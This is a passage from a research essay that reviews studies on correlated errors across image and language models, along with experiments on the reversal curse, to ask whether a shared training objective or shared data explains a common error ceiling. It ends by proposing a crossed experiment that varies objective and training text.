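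In the running example, any two of the four models share 26 of the 486 sound items. The overlap within pairs therefore equals the overlap between pairs, however we divide the models into two pairs. The shared errors in this table don't correspond to a division of the models into two methods.

Comparing error correlations can't detect an objective that sets the error rate but leaves the failed items to chance. Suppose every model trained with objective X fails each item with probability 0.2, and every model trained with objective Y does so with probability 0.1. Two X models would then both fail 4% of the items, two Y models 1%, and a mixed pair 2%. Independent errors would produce the same figures, so the error correlation is zero in all three cases. A researcher who looked only at correlations would conclude that the objective had no effect, although it fully determines the error rate. To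 detect the effect, the researcher has to change the objective and check whether the error rate changes.

### Image models with equal accuracy

The most extensive comparison of training methods at equal accuracy comes from image recognition. Mania and colleagues (2019) had found that accurate models rarely made mistakes that less accurate models avoided. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) suspected that this was because the best models at the time had all learned from labelled images in much the same way.

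Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues collected 82 models and compared each with ResNet-50, a standard network that labels 76.5% of the photographs in the ImageNet test correctly. Some models differed from ResNet-50 only in their random starting weights. Others differed in training settings, architecture, objective, or training data. For the main comparison, the researchers used only models with accuracies between 74% and 78%.

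The more the training differed, the more often exactly one of the two models was right. (For A and B, this happens on 120 of the 486 sound items, or 25%.) The most different partner was a version of ALIGN, which learns by matching images to their captions. The two models had similar error rates but made quite different errors. The ALIGN model scored 75.5% on its own, and the two scored 83.4% when combined.

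The study provides less evidence about the objective than about training in general. Only two models changed the objective while keeping the data, and one of those learned partly from another model's outputs. The pairs of models with the most different errors tended to differ in both objective and data. The models' strengths also suggest that the data is responsible. CLIP, another model that learned from captions, did better on human-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on nature. Models that differed only in architecture also had different strengths, but these didn't correspond to particular categories of image. Because the researchers selected models for similar accuracy, their main comparison can't show whether changing the objective would change the error rate.

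Rosales and colleagues later tested a range of image models on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on copies with lines drawn across them. Three of the models had nearly equal scores on the ordinary photographs:

| Model | Training | Ordinary images | Images with lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 75.9% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-50 (DINO) | Self-supervised | 75.3% | 21.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | With labels | 74.8% | 51.1% |

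The first two networks have the same architecture and size but differ in training. Self-supervised training gets its learning signal from the images instead of from labels. Changing the training made almost no difference on one test but a 13-point difference on the other. Changing the architecture from ResNet-50 to EfficientNet-B7, which is also more than twice as large, made a 16-point difference on the images with lines. With only one model of each kind, the table can't show how much of this is luck. But it does show that methods that tie on one test may differ on another, so a tie alone is poor evidence that they share a limit.

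### Language models within and across families

Two models that differ only in random seed are the closest thing to independent draws from one method. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained two such models as judges, which choose the better of two responses. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

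Errors seem to be about two thirds as correlated between different models as between two judges trained with the same method. However, those two judges started from the same Qwen model, and their seeds affected only a short final stage of training. Two models trained from scratch with different seeds might share fewer errors. The correlation between these two judges is also well below 1, probably because many of the choices are close calls that a small change in the weights can reverse. The similar judges in the study were right only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

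Hossain and colleagues also tested six stronger judges, namely three Gemini models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 comparisons, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies, 0.40 among the Gemini models, and 0.56 among GPT, Claude and Grok. If developer-specific training were the main source of shared errors, the Gemini models' errors should have correlated more strongly with each other than with those of other companies' models.

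Something the strongest models share could explain this, but next-token prediction alone can't. The smaller open-weight judges were also trained on next-token prediction, yet pairs of one strong judge and one smaller judge had an average correlation of only 0.07. The smaller models' lower accuracy limits the correlation, but only to about 0.49 at these error rates. If the objective alone determined which items models miss, we would expect a correlation much higher than 0.07.

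The effect of adjusting for difficulty depends on how difficulty is measured. When Hossain and colleagues measured it by the smaller judges' errors, the strong judges' average correlation barely changed. When they measured it by the other strong judges' errors, the correlation fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. The second measure removes anything the strong judges share, so it can't separate difficulty from a shared training cause. Wrong labels could also explain the correlation. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges' other errors were independent, judges with an 8% error rate would still show a correlation of about 0.36.

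The same study includes a small test of changing the objective. The researchers gave three open-weight models further training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and compared them with the original versions. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points and the error correlation fell from 0.174 to 0.153. This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models err alike. But the training lasted only 100 steps and used about 200 examples and one seed, and the direction of the effect depended on which models were included.

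Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. Two of the five families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. They could only be paired with models from other families, so they raised the joint error rate for cross-family pairs. Without them, the correlation was still lower for cross-family pairs than for same-family pairs (0.295 versus 0.364), and so was the joint error rate (8.9% versus 9.8%). Neither drop was statistically significant among pairs of similarly sized models, though few such pairs were left.

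We can use the identity for joint failure to measure how much of the overlap is specific to families. With the two single-model families excluded, correlated errors added 4.9 percentage points to the joint rate within families and 3.8 points across them. More than three quarters of the excess therefore remains when the models come from different developers. This part could come from anything the three families share, including difficult claims, wrong labels, web text and the objective.

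Models from the same family resemble each other more clearly in *REVERSEMATH* by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026). They reversed mathematics problems by giving the original answer and asking for one of the original numbers. For each of 20 models, they listed the problems it solved in the original form but not in reverse. The overlap between two models' lists (the problems on both lists divided by the problems on either) averaged 0.284 within families and 0.161 across them. The gap was widest on 28 problems from a 2025 competition, at 0.404 within families and 0.095 across them, and was not significant on school arithmetic, at 0.144 and 0.104.

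Zhao and colleagues argue that difficulty alone can't explain this clustering, and suggest shared data, similar later training, memorised answers and distillation as causes. The length limit, which was 4,096 tokens on most of the tests, may also contribute. Some models that reason at length did surprisingly badly. On the original MATH-500 problems, Nemotron-32B scored 54.4%, below the much smaller Gemma3-4B's 64.9%. If the limit cut off the longest answers, models from one family would tend to fail on the same long problems.

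The overlap across families also needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. On MATH-500, models solved the original but failed the reversed form for an average of 13.5% of the problems. If two models each failed on that share of problems independently, their lists of failures would have an overlap of about 0.07, while the average across families was 0.177. A cause common to all families could explain some of that excess, but some reversed problems are also harder than others for every model, which would raise the overlap too.

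Family names are only a rough guide to how similarly two models behave. Tieman and Markou instead compared the replies of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They compressed pairs of replies together, as a file-compression program would, and measured how much text structure the replies shared beyond what their length and mix of characters would predict. Pairs of models whose replies shared less structure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. After adjustment for accuracy and similarity in meaning, the rank correlation between difference in structure and shared wrong answers averaged −0.216 and was negative on all ten benchmarks.

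This effect is consistent but small. The correlation of −0.216 corresponds to about 5% of the variation in ranks, and it shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 when the researchers used stronger methods to measure similarity in meaning. The measure can still be useful. When the researchers used it to select groups of five models, a majority vote gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

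Tieman and Markou suspect that similar data, architectures and training pipelines, and possibly distillation, make models alike, but their result doesn't separate the effects of these factors. Next-token prediction can't explain why some pairs of models make more of the same mistakes than others, because every model in the comparison shares that objective. For the same reason, it can't explain Kim and colleagues' finding that pairs from one company agree more on wrong answers. Such comparisons can only reveal the effects of factors that vary between pairs, so measuring the effect of a shared objective would require training models with different ones.

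### The reversal curse

Researchers have made such interventions for the reversal curse, a failure that Berglund and colleagues described in a 2024 paper. A model that learns the invented fact "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" can often say what she directed, but it can't name her when asked who directed the film.

Left-to-right prediction offers a natural explanation. The training sentence makes the model predict the film from the name, but never the reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, training raises the probability of the forward answer towards 1, while the probability of the reverse answer never exceeds that of a random guess.

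Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared three kinds of training. The first was ordinary next-token prediction. The second was masked prediction, which hides words anywhere in a sentence and has the model fill them in from the text on both sides. In the third, the model received a copy of the sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence, and learned to predict the full sentence from left to right. The tests asked for facts that the models had seen in only one direction:

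| Test | Next-token prediction | Masked prediction | Next-token prediction after a masked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

The error rate changed when the training changed, as it should if the objective is the cause. But only the test with artificial facts used models trained from scratch. On the other two tests, masked prediction used BERT, with 340 million parameters, while the other methods used versions of Gemma with 4 billion. The differences in score on those two tests could therefore partly reflect differences between the models.

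In a further experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues kept the masking but never hid the name that the reverse question would ask for. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three tests. Masking alone was therefore not enough to make the new methods work, because the model also had to practise predicting that name.

The third method also makes it hard to separate the objective from the data. It still trains the model to predict the next token and changes only the training text, so one could attribute its success to either a new objective or new training examples.

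Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept ordinary next-token prediction and changed only the training examples, adding statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These statements contain no information about whom Alice married. Yet the success rate of a model with 1 billion parameters on reversed questions rose from almost zero to up to 50%.

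They also show why this can happen in a one-layer transformer. If the training text contains only forward facts, the network learns weights that give every possible reverse answer the same score. With the added statements, training produces different weights, which give the correct reverse answer the highest score. The proof relies on convenient assumptions, including that the network represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". Another of their example statements, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", also comes close to stating the reverse relation. Even so, the experiment shows that next-token prediction doesn't make the failure inevitable.

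Architecture matters as well. Jeon and colleagues studied masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words and can generate text in any order. The reversal curse affects these models less, and researchers usually credit the objective. But the objective doesn't explain why learning to fill the gap in "(blank) is B", where the known word is to the right of the gap, should help a model complete "B is (blank)", where that word is on the left.

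In their one-layer analysis, the support that B gives to the answer A is a product of two terms:

support for A = attention to B × stored link from B to A

Training on the forward sentence strengthens the stored link. In many current architectures, a word's position affects attention but not the link, so the reverse question can use the same link. When Jeon and colleagues changed how the network represents position, the transfer from forward to reverse changed as their analysis predicted. Larger diffusion models showed patterns consistent with this explanation.

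The experiments suggest that the failure results from left-to-right prediction combined with text that presents a fact in only one direction. Changing either one can remove much of the failure, though how well this works depends on the architecture. Someone who compared only ordinary language models would have seen nearly complete failure in every family and might have concluded that it was a limit of next-token prediction.

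### Crossing the objective with the data

The reversal experiments changed the objective in some models and the text in others. A decisive test of a shared ceiling would vary both in one experiment. Suppose researchers choose two objectives, next-token prediction and masked prediction, and two equally large collections of text from different sources, P and Q. For each of the four combinations, they train five models from scratch with different random seeds, for a total of 20 models.

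To hold the other rival factors fixed, all the models should have the same size, training tokens and later training, and none should learn from another model's outputs. The researchers should settle the training recipe before they see any test scores, so that competition can't make the results more alike. Masked prediction normally lets a model read in both directions, so the experiment also needs a version that keeps left-to-right reading, like the third method in the reversal experiments.

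Even with equal computing budgets, a model may learn faster under one objective than another. Next-token prediction gives the model something to learn from at nearly every token, while masked prediction does so only at the hidden ones. Training at two or more budgets would help, because a gap that closes as the budget grows reflects a difference in learning speed rather than in the best performance each objective allows.

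The test items need an audit like the one that reduced the invented test to 486 items, and there should be more than 486 of them. If the difference between the two objectives' failure probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.3 across items, the 95% interval for the difference in error rates on 486 items would extend at least 2.7 percentage points either way, however many seeds the researchers used.

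Before training starts, the researchers should publish the size of the change they expect. After the audit, each of the four models misses 17.7% of the items. A supporter of the objective explanation might predict that masked prediction will reduce the error rate from 18% to 11% with either collection of text. The prediction needs a reason. The hallucination bound, for example, depends on how many facts appear only once in the text, so it implies that both the data and the objective affect the error rate.

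These are four possible results, with invented error rates:

| Result | Next-token, text P | Next-token, text Q | Masked, text P | Masked, text Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the objective matters | 18% | 18% | 11% | 11% |
| Only the text matters | 18% | 11% | 18% | 11% |
| Either change helps | 18% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Neither matters | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

The first result would be strong evidence that the objective can set the error rate, and would make it a good candidate for the cause of the ceiling in A, B, C and D. The researchers could then check whether two next-token models trained on different texts miss the same items. If they shared no more errors than expected by chance, the objective would determine how many items the models miss but not which ones. The 26 misses shared by each pair among A, B, C and D would then need another explanation. The conclusion would also depend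 on whether the effect persists in models as large as those four.

If the training text alone mattered, the ceiling would more likely come from gaps or falsehoods that the developers' texts share. One could then test the earlier suggestion that C and D learned from an archive of legal records that A and B lacked. Adding that archive to A's training text should remove the 20 misses that A shares only with B, reducing A's misses from 86 to 66 and its error rate from 17.7% to 13.6%. If A still missed those 20 items, the archive would not be the explanation.

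The third result would resemble the reversal curse. The high error rate would occur only with both next-token prediction and text P, so calling either one alone the cause would be misleading. For A, B, C and D, a developer might then pass the ceiling by changing the text while keeping next-token prediction.

The fourth result would count against both explanations, provided the intervals were narrow enough to rule out a practically important difference. The researchers would then vary the architecture and the computing budget, and check again whether the remaining items are simply hard. If none of the newly trained models came near 18%, even with next-token prediction and a budget like those of the four companies, the experiment would not have reproduced the ceiling. In that case, the researchers would first investigate later training, distillation and the companies' competition on the same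 test.
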